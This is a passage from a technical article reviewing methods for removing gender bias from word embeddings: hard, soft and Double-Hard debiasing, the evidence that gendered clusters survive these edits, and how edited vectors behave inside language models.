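Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the list the weakest part of the method. They took the analogies that crowd workers had rated in 2016 and counted how many strongly gendered ones remained in a debiased Wikipedia embedding. With the 2016 list, 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones remained, although debiasing should keep the appropriate ones and remove the stereotyped ones. Their alternative, which needs no list, computes one direction from defining pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotyped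 pairs such as doctor–midwife. It edits a word only if the word's inner product with the stereotype direction is larger in absolute value than its inner product with the defining direction. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones remained.

The figures for the 2016 list seem inconsistent with the procedure. "King" and "queen" are among the 218 words, so they should keep their difference along g, while "nurse" and "surgeon" are not and should lose theirs. The percentages would be less surprising if the test had neutralized the listed words instead of leaving them unchanged. The comparison may also favor the new rule, whose second direction is learned from stereotyped analogies much like those in the test. Still, the list determines which words hard debiasing changes, so errors in it matter more than small errors in g.

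Equalizing needs its own list of word pairs, and WEFE's has 52. The benefit is clearest with pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", which end up equally close to "babysit". But equalizing also removes differences that have nothing to do with stereotypes. To grandfather a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it, and "grandmother" has no such meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a language model should assign a higher probability to "grandfather a regulation" than to "grandmother a regulation". After equalizing, "regulation" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", so the vectors no longer contain this information. The 52 pairs also include "prostate_cancer" and "ovarian_cancer", which end up equally close to every neutral medical term. That might be harmless in a program that sorts news articles, but not in one that searches medical records.

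If the user supplies no list of exempt words, the WEFE software neutralizes the entire vocabulary, and its guide warns that this may remove the gender component of "she" and "he". The guide's example for ethnicity passes "manager", "executive", "redneck", "hillbilly", "leader" and "farmer" to the algorithm as a single set to equalize. Under the 2016 formula, this makes the vectors for all six words identical outside the ethnic subspace, which most users presumably don't want.

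### Softer and simpler variants

Bolukbasi and colleagues offered soft debiasing for applications that need to keep distinctions like the one between "grandfather" and "grandmother". Instead of editing words one at a time, it looks for a single matrix T to apply to the whole vocabulary. Let the columns of W be all word vectors, those of N the neutral ones and those of B the directions of the subspace. T minimizes

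‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²,

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared entries. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between words, so the first term penalizes any change in how similar two words are. The second penalizes whatever gender component the neutral words still have. The number λ sets the balance, and afterwards the algorithm rescales every vector to length one. For 400,000 words the first term involves a matrix with 160 billion entries, but a singular value decomposition reduces the problem to matrices of 300 by 300.

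The researchers set λ to 0.2 and found that soft debiasing removed less gender bias than hard debiasing. The weighting may explain this, because the first term sums changes over every pair of words and the second sums only over the neutral words. They also write that a large λ would reproduce the neutralize step exactly, but that seems true only of the neutral words. The thousands of neutral words span all 300 dimensions, so the second term can be zero only if T reduces g to zero, which also removes the gender component from "she" and "he".

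The earlier idea was to remove gender from every word. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained a 500-dimensional word2vec embedding on about 14 million student reviews of teachers. He projected the difference between "he" and "she" out of every vector, and then the difference between "man" and "woman". He had no list of neutral words and did not equalize pairs. He wanted to see how words would relate to each other without gender, to study how students write about men and women.

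In the edited vectors, "guy" was about the sixth nearest word to "she", up from 1,826th in the originals, and "ditzy" and "bubbly" had dropped out of the top twenty. The nearest word to "bossy" was originally "pushy", but "arrogant" and "cocky" moved close to it once gender was removed. Schmidt then matched female-leaning words with the male-leaning words nearest to them in the edited space, which produced pairs such as genius–goddess and surgeon–nurse. For this purpose, the edited vectors are useful only when compared with the originals.

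Dev and Phillips debias by applying the same projection, with a single direction, to every word. They consider the list of neutral words unnecessary, and they prefer not to rescale the vectors because length also carries information. They argue that pairs with few other meanings, such as "she" and "he", should become near-synonyms once gender is removed, while "man" can keep its extra senses. They also tried versions that leave part of the gender component in place, depending on the length of the rest of the vector, and these scored about the same. The drawback of the method is that it removes gender even from words that are gendered by definition. In the worked example, "she" would become (0, 0.6, 0) and "he" (0, 0.8, 0), which point in the same direction, so cosine similarity could no longer distinguish them.

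### The 2016 results

Bolukbasi and colleagues evaluated hard debiasing by repeating their search for she–he analogies and showing 150 new pairs to crowd workers. The share that a majority rated as stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, or from 29 pairs to nine, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The paper defines a majority as five of ten raters, but its published ratings match these figures only with a cutoff of six. With a cutoff of five, the count falls from 38 to 13, which is also a drop of about two thirds.

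This drop follows almost entirely from the algebra, so it is less informative than it looks. After equalizing, she − he points exactly along g. If x and y are both neutralized, x − y has no component along g, so its cosine with she − he, the search's score, is zero. The search can therefore return only pairs with at least one exempt word, and a pair like nurse–surgeon cannot appear even if the vectors still encode the stereotype in some other way. All nine remaining stereotyped pairs, among them hostess–bartender, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper, remain because they contain a word from the list of 218 exempt words.

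The paper's best-known example has a similar explanation. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the debiased one returned "physician". After debiasing, adding she − he to "doctor" does not change its inner products with neutral words, so the top neutral answer is the nearest neighbour of "doctor".

A demonstration in WEFE's guide has the same problem with WEAT. Hard debiasing lowers the score for gender words against career and family words from 0.463 to 0.047. The test uses eight male and eight female words, which include seven of the equalized pairs, and each of these pairs contributes exactly zero by the proof above. The remaining 0.047 presumably comes from "him" and "hers", which are not on the list of equalized pairs. Such a score confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly.

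For indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimate the share of two neutral words' similarity that comes from gender by how much the similarity changes when they project out g and rescale:

β(w, v) = ( w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ) / (w·v), where w⊥ = w − w_B.

For "softball" and "receptionist", β is 67%, so removing g removes most of their similarity. For "softball" and "pitcher", it is −1%. Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line from "softball" to "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. The algebra did not guarantee this improvement, but it is only one example, and the researchers call it qualitative.

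They also checked whether the vectors were still useful. Two tests compared the vectors with human ratings of word similarity, and a third used them to solve analogies. Dev and Phillips later ran comparable tests on a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. The table gives both sets of results on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Test | Embedding | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing | Projection of every word |
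|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein–Goodenough similarity | Google News | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | – |
| WordSim-353 similarity | Google News | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 | – |
| MSR analogies | Google News | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 | – |
| WordSim-353 similarity | Wikipedia GloVe | 63.7 | 53.7 | – | 62.7 |
| SimLex-999 similarity | Wikipedia GloVe | 32.4 | 31.4 | – | 32.1 |
| Google analogies | Wikipedia GloVe | 62.3 | 56.1 | – | 56.5 |

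Hard debiasing barely lowered the Google News embedding's test scores, even when Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the tests on all three million entries. The edit leaves a typical occupation word's vector with a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the original, so the ten-point drop on WordSim-353 in the Wikipedia embedding is puzzling. Part of the reason may be that Dev and Phillips describe the equalize step differently, using each pair's offset from the average of all pairs in place of ν. If their program followed that description, they tested a different procedure. There is good evidence that hard debiasing preserves the quality of the Google News embedding, but whether it does so for other embeddings is unsettled.

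### Whether to correct the vectors at all

Several researchers objected to debiasing itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the vectors merely reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so less biased vectors could help slightly to reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at least not amplify it. They accept that the association between "computer programmer" and "he" may be a useful statistic for some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

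Bryson (2016), a computer scientist then studying the same biases, answered in a blog post within days. She granted that machines that use less biased language might improve how people talk and think, but asked who would choose the new norms. Academics, editors and bodies such as the Académie française have always influenced language openly, and she doubted that technology companies should take over this role. She also warned that machines that don't use words as people do would be harder to understand. She preferred to use embeddings to measure bias, so that people could change their culture deliberately. She described the alternative as "injected subliminal cultural change".

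Her study with Caliskan-Islam and colleagues followed a month later and made a more theoretical argument. It defines bias as any prior information, and prejudice as bias with harmful consequences. No algorithm can remove only the prejudice, because the two can't be told apart from the numbers alone, without knowledge of a society and its history. Their co-author Narayanan wrote in a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, that debiasing "necessarily harms meaning" and that developers should instead change how a system acts on what it has learned, much as people learn not to act on their implicit biases. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) sums up this criticism as a charge of "fairness through blindness".

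Whether removing the subspace changes a word's meaning depends on how meaning is defined. In a comment on the Princeton CITP post, Hal Daumé III objected that "doctor" may correlate with "male" without maleness being part of what the word means. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that equating all bias with meaning might go too far. By her definition, any edit to a word's associations changes its meaning, but that is little evidence of harm. The Google News benchmark results suggest that the practical harm is small, although the scores would barely change if the vectors lost a few gender associations.

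The vectors' close match with US labour statistics gives some support to the argument that they are a record of society. But *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) replies that text often fails to mirror reality, since people write about heads more than about kidneys, yet kidneys are not rarer. The vectors don't record the text faithfully either. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association of words in Wikipedia's word counts with their association in a word2vec embedding of the same text. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average size was about equal, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words it rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and for "nurse" from 0.190 to 1.047. The comparison relies on an estimated constant, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the same calculation was applied to both groups, and only the stereotyped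 words were exaggerated, which supports Bolukbasi and colleagues' worry about amplification.

Much of the dispute goes away if people keep both the original and the debiased vectors. *Based on billions of words on the internet* uses embeddings as evidence that writers treat "people" as closer in meaning to men than to women, and such a study needs the original vectors. Developers still have to choose which version to use in a product. Narayanan's advice works well when they know what decision their program makes. For instance, a search engine could ignore first names when it ranks the pages of John and Mary. The advice works less well for a published embedding, because its makers can't know which programs will use it, and this is the best argument for offering a debiased version.

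*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) takes a middle position, accepting editing but proposing that a person decide which associations to remove, because automatic methods also weaken wanted ones, such as "she" with "mother". This criticism applies more to projecting every word than to hard debiasing, which exempts "mother" through a list that people drew up. Bryson's fears and Bolukbasi and colleagues' hopes both depend on the edit removing most of the stereotypes, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found its effect "mostly superficial".

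## The bias that remains in the vectors

After hard debiasing, every neutralized word is equally close to "she" and "he". The procedure does not guarantee anything similar about the distances between neutral words, which Gonen and Goldberg examined in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They took the debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released, excluded the words on the gender-specific lists and kept 26,189 others. They labelled each word by its original gender leaning, measured as its projection on the difference between "he" and "she" in the original embedding. Then they tested how well a program could recover this leaning from the debiased vectors, which have no component along the gender direction.

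### Recovering gender from neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that leaned furthest towards "she" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned furthest towards "he", and sorted all 1,000 into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It does this without using the gender labels. The groups matched the labels for 99.9% of the words in the original embedding and 92.5% in the hard-debiased one, compared with about 50% for a random split.

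In the next experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and had it predict the gender of the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 98.25% with the original vectors and 88.88% with the debiased ones.

Both experiments use words with extreme leanings. The 1,000 words in the clustering test are about 4% of the vocabulary, so the result may not hold for words that leaned only slightly. A measure based on neighbours covers more ordinary words. For each word, Gonen and Goldberg calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male, and correlated this share with the word's original leaning. The correlation was 0.741 before debiasing and 0.686 after. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" are still near it. For occupations alone the correlation fell further, from 0.747 to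 0.606, so debiasing weakened the link somewhat for these words.

They also ran three WEAT tests using first names such as Amy and John instead of words like "girl" and "brother", which hard debiasing handles well. All three associations remained significant. The p-value was 0 for names with career and family words, 0.00016 for names with mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for names with science and arts. Sixteen target words can be split into two equal groups in 12,870 ways, so a p-value of 0.00016 means that only two of these splits gave a stronger association than the real one.

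A p-value doesn't show how large an association is. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran the same name tests and reported effect sizes. Hard debiasing weakened the link between women's names and family much less than the link between women's names and the arts. In word2vec vectors, the career–family effect fell from 1.89 to 1.80 and the science–arts effect from 1.57 to 0.83. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, the two effects fell from 1.81 to 1.55 and from 0.88 to 0.16.

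Once "wedding" is neutralized, it has no component along the gender direction, so its remaining association with "Amy" must come from the other 299 dimensions. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019) therefore added 2,500 pairs of first names to the list of words to equalize. In an embedding of news text, hard debiasing with a two-dimensional subspace had lowered the career–family effect from 1.74 to 1.15. With the names added, it fell to 0.59 and was no longer significant. Much of this drop follows directly from equalizing, which gives both names in a pair the same vector outside the subspace, halfway between the man's name and the woman's.

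In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) repeated the clustering and neighbour tests on only 1,312 words from *Metamorphosis*, with "she" and "he" as the sole defining pair. Hard debiasing lowered the clustering match from 99.4% to 88.9% and the neighbour correlation from 0.884 to 0.693, the same pattern as in the Google News vectors. Kenna also tried adversarial debiasing, which trains the embedding further and penalizes it when a second program can predict a word's gender projection from its vector. This lowered the figures to 66% and 0.431. But Kenna did not test whether the vectors were still useful, and scrambled vectors would also produce low figures.

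Other methods that target the gender direction have the same weakness. GN-GloVe, by Zhao and colleagues, trains GloVe vectors so that most gender information is in the last number of each vector. In Gonen and Goldberg's tests, clusters of its vectors matched gender for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was right for 96.53%.

### Why the clusters survive

Hard debiasing removes one direction out of 300, and most words had only a small component along it. Let s be the cosine of two neutral words before the edit, and a and b their projections on g. After neutralizing, their cosine is

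s_new = (s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two words have a cosine of 0.5 and projections of 0.08, the average size for occupations, debiasing lowers their cosine to 0.497. The cosine changes more for strongly gendered words. If both projections are 0.3, a cosine of 0.5 falls to 0.45, and if they are 0.3 and −0.3, a cosine of 0.1 rises to 0.21. Debiasing makes opposite-leaning words more similar and same-leaning words slightly less similar, but the same-leaning pair in this example is still more than twice as similar as the opposite-leaning pair.

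In the made-up three-dimensional embedding, neutralizing even moved "nurse" and "receptionist" closer together, from a cosine of 0.986 to 0.994. Suppose the embedding also contains "captain", at (−0.48, −0.60, 0.64). Neutralizing moves it to (0, −0.684, 0.730), equally close to "she" and "he". Its cosine is now 0 with "nurse" and −0.11 with "receptionist". Any sensible clustering will still group "nurse" with "receptionist" and leave "captain" by itself, because the words also differ in the second dimension.

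Real embeddings contain many such differences because a word's vector summarizes all its contexts. If writers describe nurses and receptionists in similar terms, partly because they imagine women in both jobs, the two words share hundreds of neighbours besides "she" and "her". The gender direction captures only the part of this pattern that also separates the words of the defining pairs. In Gonen and Goldberg's account, the direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, so removing the direction doesn't remove the association.

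### A blind spot in the measure of indirect bias

The measure β, with which Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender share of a similarity, becomes in the notation above

β = (s − s_new) / s = 1 − (1 − ab/s) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the made-up embedding, a is 0.48, b is 0.60 and s is 0.986, which gives a β of about −0.9%. Both words lean strongly female, yet the formula attributes none of their similarity to gender. The subtraction removes a good part of the inner product, but the rescaling more than restores it because the two words are just as similar in the remaining dimensions.

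β is large only if ab makes up much of s. With projections of 0.3, it is about 66% for a pair whose cosine is 0.13 but only 10% for a pair whose cosine is 0.5. The published 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" therefore probably describes two words that weren't very similar to begin with. The same goes for "maestro" and "football", at 42%. Tight groups of similar words, which are what k-means finds, get low values.

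The measure is useless for judging the debiased vectors, because neutralizing sets a and b to zero. This makes β zero for every pair of neutral words, even if the words still cluster by gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias, and they did not measure how common it was before and after the edit. The clustering and neighbour tests provide that comparison.

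### Removing more than one component

One remedy is to remove more directions. Kresin and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with GloVe, word2vec and FastText, an extension of word2vec that builds vectors from pieces of words. They computed the principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs and projected them out of the vectors, starting with the first and adding one at a time. In a separate run, they removed each component by itself. They describe no equalize step or rescaling, so they tested only the projection part of hard debiasing.

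Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero, and it stayed there as more components were removed. This is nearly true by definition, since direct bias is the projection on a gender direction and the first component is the usual estimate of that direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose again as more components were removed, and changed differently in each embedding. No single component had much influence on them.

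Meanwhile, the geometry deteriorated. Each extra subtraction necessarily moved the vectors further from their original positions. The vectors also kept fewer of their old nearest neighbours, which algebra does not guarantee and is the real drawback of the remedy. Kresin and colleagues plot their results on normalized scales, so the curves show the direction of each change better than its size.

Besides the 48% of the variance in the pair differences that the first component accounts for, they report nearly 80% for the first five components together and more than 93% for the first ten. Such shares describe only the paired words, and they depend on how many pairs there are. If n difference vectors of length one all have a positive cosine c with each other, the first component's share is

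(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

With c = 0.5, the share is 75% for two pairs, 55% for ten and 51% for fifty, although the agreement between pairs is the same in each case. Kresin and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used, but they must have used more than ten, because ten components would account for all the variance among ten pairs.

The training text matters as well. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the 2016 pairs on other corpora, the first component explained just over 40% of the variance, compared with 60% originally. When van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated Antoniak and Mimno's shuffling test in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, the first component again shrank for most sets of word pairs but grew for some.

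Gender information can remain in the vectors even when a method removes more directions and chooses them differently. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) reports that non-linear classifiers could still predict gender from GloVe vectors after a linear method had removed up to 30 directions.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

Ethayarajh and colleagues are more optimistic about projection because they prove that, under certain conditions, it is equivalent to training on unbiased text. The 2016 procedure doesn't meet those conditions, but a user can meet two of them by skipping the rescaling and projecting out all ten pair differences instead of one component.

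The other conditions are properties of the embedding. One of them, that the embedding exactly reproduces the word associations in the text, does not hold in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggerated gender of words such as "nurse" to second-order similarity, in which words are close together because they share many neighbours, as "Toronto" and "Melbourne" do. The same process presumably keeps "nurse" near "receptionist" after debiasing.

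The theorem's standard covers only the listed word pairs, so even a perfect embedding could meet it and still form gendered clusters. In a text that meets the standard, "nurse" could be equally associated with "man" and "woman" but appear near "receptionist" far more often than near "captain", and an embedding trained on that text would reproduce the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist". Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this and suggest that clusters remain because a handful of defining pairs doesn't cover every gender association. Their theorem is compatible with the experiments in *Lipstick on a Pig*, but it offers less protection than the phrase "unbiased text" suggests.

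Ethayarajh and colleagues' criticism of WEAT applies more strongly to the name tests. One flaw is that WEAT uses cosines, which divide by vector length, and the vectors of frequent words tend to differ in length from those of rare words. A word can therefore have the same inner product with two attribute words and still appear biased because one attribute word is more common. They grant that this seldom matters for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally frequent in most texts.

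The other flaw is in the effect size, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores. With one target word on each side, whose scores are s₁ and s₂, it is

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2),

which is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that "door" is more male than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and more female if they are "woman" and "man". Larger sets dampen the problem without removing it. On Wikipedia, Hall Maudslay and colleagues still obtained an effect of 1.24 for arts and science after hard debiasing, even though that test used gendered words, many of which the procedure presumably equalizes. A small leftover difference can produce a figure like that if the scores hardly vary.

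For these reasons, the name-based effect sizes and the irregular changes in WEAT scores in the 2026 experiments deserve some caution. The clustering, classifier and neighbour results are unaffected because they don't use WEAT.

### Removing a frequency direction first

Wang and colleagues thought hard debiasing could work better with a cleaner estimate of the gender direction. Earlier research had found that the dominant directions of an embedding largely reflect word frequency. They tested whether frequency also distorts the gender direction by doubling the number of sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus and retraining GloVe. The length of the boy–girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its angles to the other pairs' difference vectors also changed.

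Double-Hard Debias first subtracts the average vector from every word vector and computes the principal components of the most gendered words. For each component, it tests the effect of removing it by applying hard debiasing, clustering the 500 most female and 500 most male words with k-means, and measuring how well the clusters match gender. It selects the component whose removal gives the lowest match, removes it from the whole embedding, and applies hard debiasing. The procedure selected the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

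Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, reran the original code on the GloVe vectors. The table shows their clustering results alongside those of the other studies. Where a study clustered word sets of several sizes, the table shows the results for the largest set.

| Study | Embedding | Before | Hard debiasing | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and Goldberg | Google News word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% | – |
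| Kenna | word2vec, one book | 99.4% | 88.9% | 66% (adversarial) |
| Wang and colleagues | word2vec | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% (Double-Hard) |
| Wang and colleagues | Wikipedia GloVe | 100% | 68.1% | 59.5% (Double-Hard) |
| Aekula and colleagues | Wikipedia GloVe | 100% | 80.2% | 70.4% (Double-Hard) |

The last two rows should agree, since they concern the same vectors and methods. Aekula and colleagues could not tell whether the original researchers scaled the vectors to length one before clustering, or which random starting point they used for k-means, so they tried several combinations and reported the best result. They also noticed that a graph in the original paper shows a match of about 70%, while its table gives 59.5%, which suggests that Aekula and colleagues' figure may be closer to the correct value. Double-Hard Debias still beat hard debiasing by about ten points in their tests.

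Even so, the improvement is only weak evidence that less stereotype remains. Wang and colleagues chose which component to remove using the same clustering score, and much the same words, that they then used to measure success. They do not show that this component encodes frequency, and it might instead encode some topic that happens to separate the two groups. The career–family test with names was not used to choose the component, and its effect size hardly changed, going from 1.55 with hard debiasing to 1.53 with their method in GloVe, and from 1.80 to 1.73 in word2vec.

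The table also shows that the match after hard debiasing ranges from 68.1% to 92.5%, depending on the embedding, the words and details that papers often leave out. Every figure is well above 50%, so the finding that bias remains holds, but comparisons between studies mean little.

### Stereotype or meaning

A match of 50% would not be the right goal anyway, because scattering related words until no cluster matched gender would have damaged the embedding. Among the words Gonen and Goldberg clustered, "petite", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy" were some of the most female, and "rookie", "burly", "training_camp" and "journeyman" some of the most male. "Watercolors", "sew" and "diets" were further down the female list, and "teammates" and "knee_surgery" further down the male one. Many of the male words evidently come from sports news. "Rookie", "teammates" and "training_camp" belong together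 whatever the players' gender, and Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to preserve the associations among words about football or fashion.

Some of the 92.5% is therefore ordinary subject matter. To measure how much, we would need to see how well the same words cluster in an embedding free of stereotypes, which no one has. Hall Maudslay and colleagues come closest, by changing the training text instead of the vectors. They paired each man's name with a woman's name that was about as common and as strongly gendered. Then they swapped gendered words and paired names in a randomly chosen half of the documents, so that "he", "she" and most names would appear about equally often in every kind of context, and trained a new embedding on the result.

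The purity of the gendered clusters, which measures how well clusters and labels agree, fell by an average of 49% across news text and Wikipedia. Hard debiasing and ordinary counterfactual data augmentation did not solve the problem in the same comparison. One version of the augmentation may even make it worse, because it does not change pronouns that refer to a named person. A sentence about Tom, the successful executive, then appears twice in the training text with "he" both times.

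The drop in purity suggests that much of the clustering comes from gendered words in the text, and that the gender direction misses much of it. The clustering that remains after the swaps presumably reflects both topic and gendered words that the swaps missed. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also found that embeddings from swapped text were on average 19% better than projection-based ones at solving harmless gender analogies, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. Projection seems to remove gender information that people want to keep while leaving stereotypes in place.

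The harm from the leftover stereotypes depends on how a program uses the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg dismiss analogies with "she" and "he" as "party tricks" and worry more about programs whose input contains no explicitly gendered words. Suppose a company deletes names and pronouns from old résumés, then trains a program on them and on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The program may learn that applicants who mentioned softball were often rejected. Since "softball" lies close to other female-leaning words, the program may also mark down applicants who use those words, including some words that never occurred in the training résumés. Hard debiasing leaves most of these words close together, so it would do little to prevent this.

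They did not build such a program, so their argument shows that discrimination could happen but not how often it does. It also shows why editing the embedding can't fully solve the problem. If more women than men play softball, the word is a clue to an applicant's gender even when its vector contains no stereotype, and a program trained on biased decisions can use that clue. But a sports search engine needs "softball" to be close to "pitcher" and "infielder". No edit to the vectors can suit both programs, because the search engine needs the same similarity that misleads the other program.

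## How an edited embedding acts inside a text generator

A text generator uses word vectors to read its input and to score possible next words. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, call the vectors for these two uses the input embedding and the output embedding. Editing the input embedding changes the numbers that enter the network, while editing the output embedding changes how the final hidden state is converted into word probabilities. Developers can also freeze the edited vectors or let further training change them. The same hard-debiased vectors can therefore have very different effects in different systems.

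### Input, output and tied embeddings

Some models use a single embedding table for both input and output, a practice called weight tying. Press and Wolf tested it on LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state after each word. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, tying lowered the perplexity of a large LSTM from 78.4 to 74.3 and cut its parameters from 66 million to 51 million.

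Weight tying is now most common in smaller models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters each use one table for both input and output embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more use separate tables, as do Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that still use tying.

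An edit changes both the input and output embeddings in a tied model, but only one of them in an untied model, where the two tables need not share a gender direction. Lopardo and colleagues compared the input and output vectors of each token (a word or piece of a word) in an untied model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity was 0.012, and it rose to only 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other. Editing both tables would therefore require estimating the gender direction separately in each.

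### What decides between "she" and "he"

Dividing the probability of one next word by that of another cancels the sum over the vocabulary, which leaves only the last hidden state h and the two output vectors:

log( P(she) / P(he) ) = h·(u_she − u_he).

This formula omits the fixed offset that some models add to each word's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of "she" over "he", which is zero when the two words are equally probable.

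After equalizing, the vectors for "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction g. In the made-up embedding, the equalized vectors are (±0.714, 0.7, 0), so their difference is (1.43, 0, 0). The log-odds of "she" over "he" are therefore 1.43 times the hidden state's component along g. If that component is 0.5, the log-odds are about 0.71, and "she" is about twice as probable as "he".

Before equalizing, the difference was (1.4, −0.2, 0), so a hidden state of (0.5, 0, 0) gave log-odds of 0.70. Equalizing hardly changed these odds. It stopped the second coordinate from affecting the choice, but the component along g has as much influence as before.

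Hard debiasing makes neutralized words equally distant from "she" and "he", but not hidden states. The network computes a hidden state from the whole context, and nothing in the procedure removes that state's component along the gender direction g. A useful generator needs this component to continue "My sister said that" with "she". However, the component produces a stereotype if it also appears after "The nurse said that".

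Neutralizing matters when the model chooses between neutral words, such as "nurse" and "captain" after "She works as a". The output vector for "nurse" minus the one for "captain" is (0.96, 1.24, −0.04) before the edit and (0, 1.41, −0.05) after it. The hidden state's component along g no longer affects the choice, but its second coordinate has slightly more influence. If female contexts tend to produce hidden states with a high second coordinate, the model will still favour "nurse".

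### How the removed component comes back

A network can rebuild the gender component even if its input vectors are frozen. After neutralizing, "nurse" is (0, 0.730, 0.684) and "captain" is (0, −0.684, 0.730). Suppose a layer multiplies the second coordinate by 0.7 and writes the result into the first coordinate of the hidden state. The hidden state's component along g is 0.51 after "nurse" and −0.48 after "captain". If the output layer uses the equalized pronoun vectors, the odds are about 2 to 1 for "she" after "nurse" and for "he" after "captain".

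If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, training will tend to produce a weight that makes "she" more likely after "nurse", because that improves the predictions. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could recover gender from debiased vectors, and a generator's layers can use the same coordinates.

If the vectors are trainable, the component can also return to the table itself. Press and Wolf derive how much each output vector changes in one training step. With a step size η and predicted probability p, the vector of the word that actually comes next changes by

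η (1 − p) h,

and the vector of every other word changes by −η p h. Suppose "nurse" follows a context whose hidden state has a component of 0.5 along g. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.01, this single occurrence raises the gender component of "nurse" from 0 to about 0.05. Male contexts push it the other way, so the component settles at a level that reflects the text.

In an untied model, every training step updates a word's output vector, but its input vector changes only when that word has just been fed to the model. An edit to a rare word's input vector should therefore last longer than an edit to its output vector.

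Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found evidence of both effects in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured how much more strongly a program linked an occupation to "he" than to "she" in otherwise identical sentences. They say their debiasing step changes only neutral words, which suggests that they neutralized without equalizing.

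In a program that kept its downloaded vectors fixed, debiasing lowered the average gap from 3.00 to 2.03. About two thirds of the bias therefore came from something other than the removed component. A second program updated its vectors during training. Debiasing them before training lowered the gap only from 2.95 to 2.50, and debiasing them again afterwards lowered it to 1.38. Lu and colleagues conclude that the program had relearned the bias, since otherwise the second edit would have had nothing to remove. This isn't proof, because the second edit may also have removed a slightly different direction, but relearning is expected from the update rule.

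Language models also develop a gender direction when they start from random vectors. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed this process in a tied LSTM trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They trained a classifier to tell male words from female ones by their vectors, and its accuracy was about 85% after the LSTM's first pass through the text and 93% after its third. A single dimension of the vectors was eventually enough for about 90% accuracy, although the other dimensions also contained some gender information.

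That one number mainly separated female words from all other words, while information about male words was spread over the other numbers. Removing a single direction might therefore affect the two genders unequally. Van der Wal and colleagues report that debiasing the input vectors can reduce bias in the model's later behaviour, but warn that a naive edit may introduce new biases.

One way to prevent relearning in the table is to keep the projection in place during training. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested this with BERT, a language model, which was trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Projecting the he–she direction out of BERT's input vectors only at test time had little effect, but doing so during the further training as well reduced bias. This success may not extend to text generation, because the link between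 "nurse" and "she" does little to help a network judge sentence pairs but helps a language model predict pronouns.

### Editing a trained language model

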